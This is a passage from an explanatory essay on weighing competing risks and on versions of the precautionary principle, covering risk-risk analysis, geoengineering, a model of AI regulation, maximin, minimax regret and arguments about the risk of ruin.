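Timing matters when weighing the risks of chlorine, but not those of airbags, which both save and kill people during a crash. Contaminated water can make people ill within days, while any cancer from chlorinating it may take decades to appear. The later harm still counts, but the delay gives people a chance to find a better way of treating the water.

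Graham and Wiener offer no formula for combining these comparisons into one answer. They exclude deaths that may result when regulation makes people poorer, arguing that any public spending could have that effect. Sunstein includes these deaths. Two analysts can therefore follow the method faithfully and still disagree about the arsenic limit.

Esty found the book's central advice, to "treat the whole patient", too abstract to be of much use. He preferred a proposal by the judge Stephen Breyer for a small group of experts with authority over several agencies. Graham and Wiener cautiously supported modest central oversight but did not want a "physician king" to settle every tradeoff. Their caution seems reasonable, since the steps above involve judgments about fairness on which experts have no special authority. But if every agency weighs risks in its own way, people with no say in the decisions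 may still be ignored.

Analysts also need to know when to stop looking for side effects, because every side effect has side effects of its own. Wiener suggests comparing the likely improvement from studying one more effect with the expense of the study and the harm caused by delay. Suppose the study would take a month, during which an unregulated hazard would kill four people. If there is a one in ten chance that the study will lead to a change that saves 20 lives, its expected benefit is two lives, which is less than the four lost by waiting, so the regulator should act without it.

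### Options that lower both risks

Weighing helps officials choose between two risks, but reducing both is better. Wiener illustrates this with a "risk protection frontier", a curve showing the most protection against one risk that a society can achieve for each level of protection against the other. At one point on the curve, powerful airbags save many adults but kill some children. At another, weaker airbags kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Moving along the curve always means that more of one group and fewer of the other survive. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat shifts the whole curve outwards, so more adults and more children survive. Graham and Wiener call such a change a risk-superior move.

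Another of their examples, the requirement that children ride in the back seat, needed no invention, which suggests that the country had not reached its frontier. Some of the best options may already exist, but officials overlook them because they see the decision as a choice between two risks. For instance, the hospital's AI could remove the old files from use at once but keep a recoverable copy for a month. The administrator would not have to wait, and a mistaken order would do no permanent damage. But the copies would be a problem if the law required the hospital to destroy the files, so a risk-superior move needs the same scrutiny as any other precaution.

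Finding such an option can take years, and in the meantime someone has to choose between the risks. Wiener therefore recommends planning to revise decisions as evidence arrives. A regulator can approve a drug for a small group of patients before extending it to others, or review a safety standard every five or ten years. But monitoring is expensive, and companies find it hard to invest when rules keep changing. Wiener adds that nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended civilisation, and regards such risks as the strongest case for precaution, though the precaution might itself create a catastrophic risk.

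### Side effects that do good

Rascoff and Revesz object that analysts who weigh risks in this way count the harmful side effects of regulation but leave out the beneficial ones. Limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts reduced air pollution, as intended, but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies to limit greenhouse gases should also reduce ordinary air pollution, and wetlands that treat wastewater also provide habitats for wildlife. In medicine, aspirin began as a painkiller and is now also used to prevent heart attacks.

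Omitting a rule's incidental benefits can change a decision. Suppose a rule prevents 50 deaths from its target risk, causes 60 by another route and happens to prevent 30 more. An analyst who counts the harmful side effect but not the beneficial one will reject the rule because it seems to cause a net ten deaths, when it actually prevents a net 20.

Rascoff and Revesz support the charge mainly by citing what scholars, judges and legislators had written. Sunstein defined the problem as one in which reducing one health risk increases another, and did not discuss the opposite case. The judges who made the EPA study the benefits of ozone did not mention a duty to study the side benefits of regulation. At least 17 bills in the 1995–96 Congress mentioned "substitution risks", but the main reform bills of the period did not mention side benefits. Rascoff and Revesz trace the pattern to the method's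 origins. It gained influence when Republicans wanted less regulation, partly as a way around laws that forbade agencies to consider costs. This evidence establishes a bias in how people described and used the method, but not how many good regulations the bias defeated.

A post on OUPblog later stated the charge more bluntly, accusing Graham's theory of "the fallacy that all unintended consequences are bad." That is unfair, because *Risk vs. Risk* mentions "coincident risk reductions", but Graham and Wiener argued that these would be rarer than countervailing risks. A well-organised group can persuade officials to move a risk from its own members onto people who take no part in the decision. They thought that no similar pressure produces accidental benefits, and that officials would tend to remove any that arose.

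Rascoff and Revesz answer that this explains too little. Lack of a voice is only one of the causes of side effects that Graham and Wiener identify. The argument also applies only to the bottom row of their table, where the new risk falls on different people. It gives no reason to expect harmful side effects to outnumber beneficial ones when they fall on the same people the precaution protects, as with fish or chlorine.

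Wiener has since replied that the 1995 book already called for analysts to count both kinds of effect, and pointed to later work with Graham and others that does so. For example, Wiener notes that Covid-19 restrictions caused depression and hunger but also reduced air pollution. The two sides now agree that both kinds of effect should count, but Rascoff and Revesz were right about the emphasis. The fourfold table has no place for a benefit, so an official who uses it will look only for harm.

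### The dispute over solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by putting particles in the upper atmosphere. It might reduce the harm from climate change but would carry risks of its own, so it seems a natural case for weighing all the risks together. In June 2023 the White House science office recommended comparing the two sets of risks, as the US National Academy of Sciences had done in 2021.

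Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) objects to this framing. The comparison tends to suggest that the only alternative to geoengineering is climate change with no further emissions cuts, which would make almost anything look attractive. It omits faster cuts, removal of carbon dioxide from the air, and adaptation. It also assumes that governments would use the technology to reduce climate risk. A government might instead use it to hide the effects of continued fossil-fuel burning, or to gain an advantage over a rival, whose response could be dangerous.

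Another objection is that the word "risk" suggests something calculable, but for many effects of geoengineering, nobody knows the likelihood, the size of the harm or how many people it would reach. Analysts may therefore leave out plausible harms they can't quantify. They may also become so confident about the scale of the climate threat that they excuse undemocratic responses to it. Legal Planet nevertheless accepts that the method could be useful if analysts specified which climate risks geoengineering would avert, considered cases where several countries act at cross purposes, and examined whether the people facing the worst risks had a say.

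Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener reply to such criticisms in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (2026), where SRM stands for sunlight reflection methods. They say critics have mistaken a narrow version of risk-risk analysis for the whole of it. In their view, a proper analysis compares many policies and combinations of policies, including deep cuts in emissions. It also includes conflict between states and failures of government, even when nobody can measure them. They argue that public participation needs such analysis, because organisers cannot invite everyone affected until they know who will be affected. They also reject the idea that studying geoengineering amounts to endorsing it, since a government might attempt it whether or not anyone has studied the risks.

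The reply succeeds as a defence of the method at its best, and it accepts most of the conditions that Legal Planet laid down. It is less effective against the complaint about how the method is used, because advocates can still publish the narrow comparison and call it risk-risk analysis. The broad version also gives people better information without settling how cautious they should be. Borsuk and colleagues say that it is "not a prescriptive decision rule" and that people can combine it with cost-benefit analysis, precautionary reasoning or an approach based on justice. Someone who puts avoiding catastrophe first and someone who adds up expected costs could accept the same list of risks and still disagree about geoengineering.

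### Stopping, waiting or going ahead

Kaivanto (2025), an economist at Lancaster University, does attempt a rule, using a model of AI regulation in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. The paper starts from two camps that appear opposed. One wants precautions against the dangers of AI before scientists are certain about them. The other invokes an "innovation principle", promoted by industry groups in the European Union since 2013, under which officials should fully assess how a regulation would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because both allow for wrongly restricting and wrongly allowing to each do finite harm that officials can compare. The strong versions conflict because under each, one of those errors is too bad to trade against the other.

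The central quantity in the model is a ratio:

expected cost ratio = (chance of being harmless × cost of wrongly restricting) ÷ (chance of being harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

Each cost is how much worse the error is than the right decision in the same circumstances. A low ratio favours stopping the technology, and a high ratio favours letting it go ahead. For ratios in between, Kaivanto recommends waiting while monitoring.

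The width of the middle range depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose scientists give each AI product a danger score. Harmful products score higher on average, but the scores overlap. A regulator can use signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with unreliable signals, to set the score above which a product should be restricted. If one kind of error (restricting a harmless product or allowing a harmful one) is much worse than the other, the best cutoff is so extreme that almost any score would lead to the same decision, and there is no point in waiting for the score.

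Kaivanto illustrates this with evidence so weak that a harmful product outscores a harmless one only 56% of the time. Kaivanto treats a decision as settled when there is less than about a 1 in 250 chance that the score would change it. Under these assumptions, a regulator should stop a product if the ratio is below about 0.57 and allow it if the ratio is above about 1.75.

In an invented case, a regulator is deciding whether to ban an AI tool that sorts hospital scans by urgency, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the tool is harmful. Banning a harmless tool would forfeit $20 million in benefits, and allowing a harmful one would do $400 million of damage. The expected cost of a ban is $18 million (90% of $20 million), and the expected cost of allowing the tool is $40 million (10% of $400 million). The ratio of the first to the second is 0.45, so the regulator should ban the tool.

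The regulator then learns that a ban would push hospitals towards an older program whose errors would cost $10 million. This countervailing risk raises the cost of wrongly restricting to $30 million. It also lowers the extra cost of wrongly allowing to $390 million, because even a justified ban would do $10 million of harm. The table shows the result, and what would happen if a trial then changed the regulator's estimate of the danger.

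| Chance that the tool is harmful | Older program's errors counted? | Expected cost of wrongly restricting | Expected cost of wrongly allowing | Ratio | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $18 million | $40 million | 0.45 | Stop |
| 10% | Yes | $27 million | $39 million | 0.69 | Wait and monitor |
| 3% | Yes | $29.1 million | $11.7 million | 2.5 | Go ahead |
| 20% | Yes | $24 million | $78 million | 0.31 | Stop |

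Better evidence makes waiting more attractive. If a harmful tool outscored a harmless one 76% of the time, the middle range would run from about 0.04 to 23, and all four rows would fall inside it. If the evidence were worthless, the middle range would shrink to the single value 1, and the regulator should stop or go ahead at once. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who do not trust the science see no reason to wait, so a small difference in how they value the two errors can lead one group to demand a ban and another to demand no restrictions.

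The advice to wait is the least well supported part of the model. The mathematics allows for only two decisions, restricting and allowing, and in the middle range the choice between them should depend on the score. Waiting is Kaivanto's interpretation of that result, and the formula doesn't include any losses from it. This omission matters little if the regulator can run a cheap trial in a few hospitals, but it matters a great deal if people are being harmed in the meantime, as when an AI holds up a drug recall. Anyone who uses the model to justify a delay needs to subtract those losses from the value of what the delay might reveal.

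Kaivanto's preferred way of waiting is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. The limits cap the damage if the product is harmful, and both sides learn what the errors would cost. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will dispute every number in the calculation. The approach also fails for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and so nobody can estimate the costs of restricting or allowing them. The same is true of an AI agent that will carry out any order, which is a reason to compare these costs separately for each kind of instruction.

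## The defence of precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms

Kaivanto's ratio, like most ways of weighing risks, needs an estimate of how likely each harm is. It also assumes that a large enough gain can make up for any loss. Both assumptions look weakest for the gravest threats. Nobody has statistics on how often civilisations like ours end, and if ours ended, nobody would be left to enjoy the gains from taking the risk. Some philosophers and risk analysts therefore give up the strong precautionary principle as a general rule but defend a narrower one for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Sunstein has come to accept part of the narrower principle.

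### Choosing by the worst outcome

Most of these defences start from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To use it, people have to know the possible outcomes and rank them from best to worst, but they don't have to know how likely each outcome is or how much better one is than another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which higher numbers are better.

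| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects option 1, because its worst outcome is 6 and option 2's is 5. The chooser gives up 8 points in the first scenario to gain 1 point in the second. This could make sense if 5 fell below some vital threshold, for instance if the numbers were days of food and the journey took six days. Otherwise it is excessively cautious, and it would be absurd if the first scenario had a 99% chance, because option 2 would then be worth 14.9 on average and option 1 only 6.99.

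Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, repeats a well-known example from the economist John Harsanyi. A New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. Under maximin, the New Yorker should take the tedious job because the plane might crash. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a road to visit a friend. Defenders of maximin accept that it gives the wrong answer in such cases and argue that it suits only special circumstances.

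### Gardiner's conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls described those circumstances in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would occupy in it. Someone who might turn out to be the worst-off member has a strong reason to choose a society in which even the worst position is tolerable. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's reasons for using maximin here into a "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle." Under it, officials should follow maximin when four conditions hold:

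- They have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could hardly accept.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice that Sunstein quotes in *'We simply do not know'* (2024). Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. Maximin favours B, and almost everyone would choose it. Changing one detail of the example at a time shows how much each condition matters.

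If the odds are known and A carries a one in ten million chance of being shot, many people would take the $100, since they accept a similar chance of death on a short car journey. Even rough odds can be enough to decide. If someone regards being shot as equivalent to losing $5 million, an extra $100 is worth the risk only if the chance of being shot is below 1 in 50,000. A person who is confident that the chance is higher can reject A simply by weighing the risk against the money. Maximin therefore makes a difference only when the true odds might be above or below such a threshold. Clarke points out that complete ignorance of the odds is rare, since even generals going to war have some basis for judging which strategies are likely to succeed. Gardiner allows for this by including cases where officials have probabilities but also have good reason to discount them sharply.

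If the worst outcome under A is a punch on the arm, the gamble becomes reasonable, because the chooser could accept losing it. If the chooser might be shot in the leg under B, maximin still selects B as long as that is less bad than being shot under A. But B is no longer safe, so there is less reason to give up the extra money for it. The minimum that maximin guarantees must itself be acceptable. Sometimes people cannot even rank the worst outcomes, as in Clarke's example of a choice between a policy that risks extreme warming and one that risks extreme famine.

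The condition that threats be realistic is a plausibility threshold. According to Hopster, scholars seem to agree that the precautionary principle needs one, though Gardiner admits that it is hard to say where to draw the line between realistic and unrealistic threats.

Clarke, a critic, grants that Gardiner's principle has an advantage over the strong version. It compares the worst outcomes of all the options and picks one option, so it does not forbid everything. Gardiner thinks it also matches everyday caution, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that this or any other single rule captures precaution, and describes several precautionary practices in navigation that nobody could rank by strength. Gardiner's principle can be useful without being the core of precaution, but it then needs a defence that does not depend on matching people's intuitions.

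Sunstein objects that the principle may be trivial, because people hardly need a rule to avoid a catastrophe when they would give up almost nothing by doing so. The principle is not quite trivial, since officials who follow it would act even when they can't supply the probabilities that cost-benefit analysis requires. But the objection shows that the principle depends heavily on the condition about gains.

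### Caring little about the gains

Suppose option A offers a treatment that would save the chooser's dying child instead of the $100. Many parents would choose A, even though the odds are still unknown and they might be shot. Maximin looked sensible in the original example largely because $100 is a small prize.

Clarke argues that few disputes in which people invoke precaution resemble the original example. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could give the whole world a secure food supply. Opponents reply that the crops are unlikely to do so, that there are other ways to achieve food security, and that the dangers are greater than supporters admit. They do not claim that food security hardly matters. Gardiner treats the first two replies as arguments about whether the condition on gains holds. Clarke finds this highly implausible, because people who try so hard to show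 that food security can be achieved by other means evidently care about it a great deal.

Gardiner is right about the reply that farmers could feed everyone without modified crops. The gain from the crops should be measured from what the cautious option guarantees, so if farmers could do this, the gain would be small even though food security is very important. But the other reply, that the crops are unlikely to work, depends on a judgment of probability. If officials can judge how likely the benefits are, they may also be able to judge how likely the harms are, and they would then have less reason to use maximin.

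The economist Jonathan Aldred proposes another reading, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which officials may care about the gains, but the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. This fits human extinction better than ordinary deaths. Almost everyone would say that no salary makes up for dying, yet people fly to Chicago for better jobs. If Aldred's reading applied to every outcome that money cannot compensate for, maximin would again forbid the flight unless someone knew the odds of a crash.

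Climate change is a harder test, but Gardiner argues that it meets the conditions because the climate is too complex for anyone to assign reliable odds, the damage might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable. The philosopher Henry Shue argues similarly, based on what people owe to later generations, that cutting emissions quickly would place an acceptable burden on people alive today, whereas cutting them slowly would risk the lives of people who have no say in the decision.

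Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, reply that Rawls could stipulate the conditions for maximin because he was constructing a thought experiment, in which people in identical positions chose between two well-defined societies, one of which was sure to be tolerable. Climate policy, by contrast, has no single decision-maker, and many of the people it would affect are already in desperate circumstances. A government that acts boldly may lose power to one that abandons the effort, or its factories may move to countries with laxer rules. Nobody knows enough about what a worldwide energy system without carbon emissions would look like to promise that the cautious option will be cheap.

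These objections do not refute Gardiner's principle, because Gardiner already says that the dispute over climate policy is about whether its conditions hold. But they show that "caring little" is ambiguous when one group gives up the gains and another receives the protection. Shue's case is strong against wealthy people who want to keep a few comforts, but much weaker against a poor country that would have to postpone its first reliable electricity supply.

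A short delay meets the condition more easily than a ban, because it gives up less. Holding the hospital's deletion order for a day barely inconveniences the administrator, but holding the drug recall for a day has a significant downside.

### A dying lake and two rules

Minimax regret is one of the main alternatives to maximin for people who don't know the odds. An outcome's regret is the difference between it and the best outcome that any option would have produced in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example with the two scenarios, the largest regret is 8 for option 1 and 1 for option 2, so minimax regret favours option 2, which is also the common-sense choice.

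The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case in 1997 in which the two rules lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Its managers can add large amounts of iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die either way. All agree that the iron will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. If the managers add iron and the lake still dies, the total is −17.

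| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst figure in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of adding iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Value of doing nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Regret from adding iron | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret from doing nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Under maximin, the managers should do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. They should add the iron under minimax regret, because doing nothing when the iron would have worked loses 7 points they could have saved, whereas adding it unnecessarily loses only 5.

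Hansson takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome, and considers doing nothing the precautionary choice because only the iron could cause that outcome. Chisholm and Clarke (a different Clarke) had argued in 1993 that minimax regret is a better interpretation of precaution. Minimax regret gives some weight to the benefits people forgo, and if the damage from omitting a measure would be large enough, it can recommend the measure even though it might not work.

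They seem right about the lake. Under maximin, the managers should reject the iron however mild its side effects, because a dead lake and a sick deer are worse than a dead lake alone. For the same reason, doing nothing would beat almost any precaution that has drawbacks and might fail to stop the catastrophe. Under minimax regret, the iron is the better choice as long as its side effects are less than half as bad as the death of the lake.

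Minimax regret, however, requires its users to say how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires only a ranking. If the managers had counted the death of the lake as −9, doing nothing would have had a largest regret of 4, and under minimax regret they would have left the lake alone.

This case also fails Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. Maximin guarantees only a dead lake, which is hardly acceptable, and the managers care a great deal about the gain above that minimum, a living lake.

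### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Most precautions make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. Maximin is a poor guide to choosing among them because every option still has the same worst outcome, so the rule gives no reason to prefer a 2% chance of disaster to a 10% chance.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is that people can't assign precise probabilities and should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known. Gardiner relies on the first reason. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) develops the second into an alternative to the strong precautionary principle.

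The standard method weights each outcome by its probability. In Buchak's method, a decision-maker starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a figure that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square that chance, so a 90% chance of an improvement counts as only 81%.

Suppose that under current policy the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the future has a value of 0 if catastrophe occurs and 100 if it does not. A precaution would cut the chance to 2% but reduce the value of a future without catastrophe to 88.

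| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Standard method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90% | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Precaution | 98% | 88 | 86.2 | 84.5 |

The standard method favours the current policy, and the cautious method favours the precaution. A cautious person would still reject the precaution if it sacrificed too much. If it reduced the value of a safe future to 80, for example, it would score only 76.8 under the cautious method, which is less than the current policy scores.

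Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are with their own lives. Some would gamble on a music career where others would choose law. Buchak argues that someone who decides for people whose attitudes are unknown should give bad outcomes as much weight as the most cautious reasonable person would. Nobody can ask future generations how much risk they would accept, so governments should be very cautious about the climate on their behalf.

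This captures much of what defenders of precaution want, without the absurdities of maximin, and it explains why a government might owe future generations more caution than a person owes themselves. But it requires at least rough probabilities, so it does not help in the cases Gardiner designed his principle for.

### Repeated risks of ruin

Buchak notes that repeating a gamble usually makes it safer. Suppose someone can choose between a sure $4 and a coin flip that pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails. A cautious person might take the $4. But over thousands of such choices, the coin is almost certain to pay an average of close to $5 per flip, and nearly everyone would prefer the flips.

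This reasoning fails if a loss ends the game. Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues based their defence of precaution on that exception in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They call a loss from which there is no recovery "ruin." If each exposure to a danger carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*. If the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is that figure multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore:

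1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance of ruin each time | After 100 exposures | After 1,000 exposures | After 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

However small *p* is, the chance of ruin approaches certainty if the exposures continue for long enough. Large gains along the way do not change this. A bet that doubles a gambler's money 99% of the time and otherwise takes everything has an excellent average result. But if many gamblers each played it 1,000 times, only about 1 in 23,000 would have any money left, and the average would be high only because those few held enormous sums. Humanity has only one planet, so it can't average its results across many.

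Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should refuse even a small risk of ruin, whatever the benefits, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want to take it. They limit this rule to harms that could spread through a whole system and never be undone, and recommend ordinary risk management for everything else. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which farmers plant across the world and which might interact with ecosystems in ways nobody can foresee. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because they expect the damage from an accident to stay local.

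The arithmetic is correct, but real dangers may not fit its assumptions. The formula treats each exposure as a separate risk of the same size. But whether a modified crop is dangerous is probably fixed from the start. If it has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of ruin is at most 1% however many harvests there are, and each harmless harvest is some evidence that the crop is safe. The total risk also stays small if people learn to control a danger. A risk of ruin that starts at 1% a year and halves every year never adds up to more than 2%.

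A further objection is that every course of action carries some chance of ruin, including refusing a new technology. Suppose civilisation faces a 0.1% chance of destruction each century from existing dangers. A new technology would add a 0.01% chance per century but halve the existing danger to 0.05%. Over 100 centuries, the chance of destruction would be about 9.5% without the technology and 5.8% with it. Refusing the technology to avoid its risk of ruin would therefore make ruin more likely. A rule that allows no risk of ruin faces Sunstein's original objection that it forbids every option.

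Taleb and colleagues can answer part of this objection. Life has survived natural dangers for billions of years, so the chance that they will destroy it in any one century must be very small. A new technology has no such record. But this argument does not apply to recent dangers created by humans, such as nuclear war, which a new technology might reduce.

The argument also depends on the length of time considered. If the chance of ruin is one in a billion each year, it would take almost 700 million years for the cumulative chance to reach 50 percent. The argument is strongest when people have some evidence that *p* is above zero and expect enough exposures in a period they care about. Genetically modified crops now look like a poor example, and Sunstein calls their use in such arguments "badly out of date."

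Even so, people should consider their total exposure to a danger, because a series of decisions can be reckless even if each one looks safe. If a company's AI agent carries out 10,000 orders a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an unrecoverable loss of data, there is a 63% chance of at least one such loss. Most companies would survive it and could tighten their procedures afterwards, so this is not ruin in Taleb's sense. A loss that destroyed the company would be ruin, because the company could not recover and learn from it.

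### How far Sunstein came round

*Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005), the book that attacked the strong version of the precautionary principle most fully, also proposes replacements for it. Its chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle." Sunstein argues that when nobody can assign probabilities to catastrophic risks, regulators might do best to follow maximin and eliminate the worst of the worst-case scenarios. His example is global warming. The chapter also supports special care over irreversible harms, and margins of safety for some risks that fall short of catastrophe.

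*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, an article published the following year, gave separate names to the principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Sunstein offers three reasons for the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophic risk is, even when its probability is low. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes no one can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Only this third reason justifies a departure from weighing risks and benefits, since a better calculation could in principle correct the first two problems.

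The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle rests on the value of keeping options open. Suppose a dam would bring $10 million in benefits, but there is a 50% chance that it would flood the only habitat of a unique species, whose loss is valued at $15 million. Building now has an expected value of $2.5 million ($10 million minus half of $15 million). If a year-long survey could establish whether the species is there, the developer could wait for the result and build only if it is absent, which has an expected value of $5 million. Waiting is therefore worth up to $2.5 million, because the developer can still build after the survey but cannot undo the flooding. Precautions can be irreversible too. A country that closes its coal mines and builds a new energy system cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be slight, so the same reasoning sometimes favours waiting before regulating.

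Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, is more guarded. In general, Sunstein writes, the rule is "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off. It becomes attractive under any of four conditions:

- The worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst outcomes are highly improbable, but bad enough that eliminating them is still worth the cost.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", which Sunstein describes as very bad outcomes being more probable than merely bad ones. (Statisticians usually mean something weaker, that extreme outcomes are rare but less rare than a bell curve would suggest.)
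- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, cost-benefit analysis may well give the same answer. A 10% chance of losing $10 billion and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100 trillion both have an expected cost of $1 billion, so a $500 million precaution that removes either risk is worth buying. Fat tails mainly mean that analysts may have underestimated the likelihood of disaster. Only the last condition, which is where Rawls and Gardiner start, requires a different kind of reasoning. Sunstein has therefore conceded that a precautionary principle can be coherent and useful, but he continues to weigh costs and benefits wherever they can be quantified.

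Sunstein also thinks that fat tails and unknown probabilities leave a difficult problem if eliminating a danger is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. New technologies may bring "miracles", outcomes as good as the worst cases are bad, with probabilities that are just as hard to estimate. Maximin ignores these possibilities. Rowell observes in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* that scholars have written a great deal about managing catastrophes and almost nothing about managing their opposites, such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne diseases.

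Gardiner's principle takes the benefits of a risky technology into account, because it applies only when people care little about the gains they would give up. People who might gain a cure for cancer care a great deal, so the principle will seldom apply to technologies that offer such hopes, including some that its supporters would most like to restrict. It fits better where the riskier option offers little more than a somewhat richer version of ordinary life, as some carbon emissions in wealthy countries do, than it fits a vaccine that might stop a pandemic.

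## When acting and waiting could each be catastrophic

A precautionary principle that covers only catastrophes avoids many of the conflicts Sunstein described. In the arsenic case, neither the water nor the cost of cleaning it would kill many more than a hundred people a year, so the narrow principle would not apply and officials could compare the deaths. When only one option could be catastrophic, officials following the principle would avoid it. The principle contradicts itself only when both options could be catastrophic, but the philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that a critic can always imagine a way for each option to lead to catastrophe.

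### Imagined catastrophes

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain Manson's argument against what Manson calls the catastrophe principle, which requires a precaution against any activity that might cause a catastrophe, even if the only reason for concern is that nobody can rule the catastrophe out. But nobody can rule out that the precaution will cause a catastrophe either. Suppose governments ban fossil fuels to prevent extreme warming. The ban might wreck the world economy, the collapse might start a nuclear war, and smoke from burning cities might block the sun and starve the survivors. The catastrophe principle applies even to far-fetched possibilities like this one, so it requires governments both to ban fossil fuels and not to ban them.

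Manson modelled the argument on a well-known reply to Blaise Pascal. Pascal held that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of eternal suffering outweighs any inconvenience of belief. Critics answered that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes them for believing as insurance. If both gods are possible, the fear of eternal suffering no longer favours belief.

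Exempting precautions that could themselves be catastrophic would not rescue the catastrophe principle if a bare possibility of catastrophe were enough, because every precaution would qualify and the principle would never require anything. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed in 1984 that people should take predictions of doom more seriously than predictions of bliss but, as Turner and Hartzell point out, he did not say how much more. His rule also doesn't help here, because both predictions are of doom.

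Sunstein's argument relied on plausible harms, such as dangerous substitutes for asbestos. Manson's needs less evidence because it relies on harms that are merely conceivable, but for the same reason it works only against versions of the principle that treat any conceivable catastrophe as a reason to act. It doesn't work against Gardiner's version, because one of that version's conditions is that the threats be realistic.

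### Deciding which threats are realistic

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, describes how such a condition would work. Officials first ask whether there are good grounds for taking a threat seriously, such as a known mechanism, independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts or historical precedents. They apply a second rule only to threats that pass this plausibility threshold: the worse the possible harm, the less evidence they need before acting. The order matters because applying the second rule first would let the size of an imagined harm make up for a lack of evidence. For example, some people fear that 5G phone networks will cause terrible illness, but the threshold excludes this fear because it has no credible scientific basis.

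Turner and Hartzell regard the threshold as a difficulty for the principle. Every risky activity passes if it is too low, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, which is what it was meant for. They see no clear way to decide how much evidence is enough, and note that intuitions about harm have often been wrong, as when people assumed for many years that forest fires always damaged the environment. These are good reasons to expect disputes about borderline threats, but a vague boundary can still exclude clear cases such as the fossil fuel ban that ends in nuclear winter.

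Phillips-Robins (2022) objects in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that a probability threshold makes the principle unnecessary. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear power accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not, so officials need probabilities to set the threshold. Phillips-Robins argues that once officials have those probabilities, they may as well weigh costs and benefits.

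Judging whether a threat is realistic takes much less information than calculating its expected damage. In an example Hopster invented, scientists put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1% and 18%. That range is enough to show that the threat is realistic. But the expected damage is 18 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom, so a cost-benefit analysis could support very different policies depending on which estimate it used.

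Phillips-Robins's stronger point is that acting and waiting often both carry a realistic risk of catastrophe. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it. Missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or might provoke one. Requiring catastrophes to be plausible answers Manson's objection, which relies on catastrophes that need only be conceivable, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's objection in cases like these.

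### Two puzzles about the threshold

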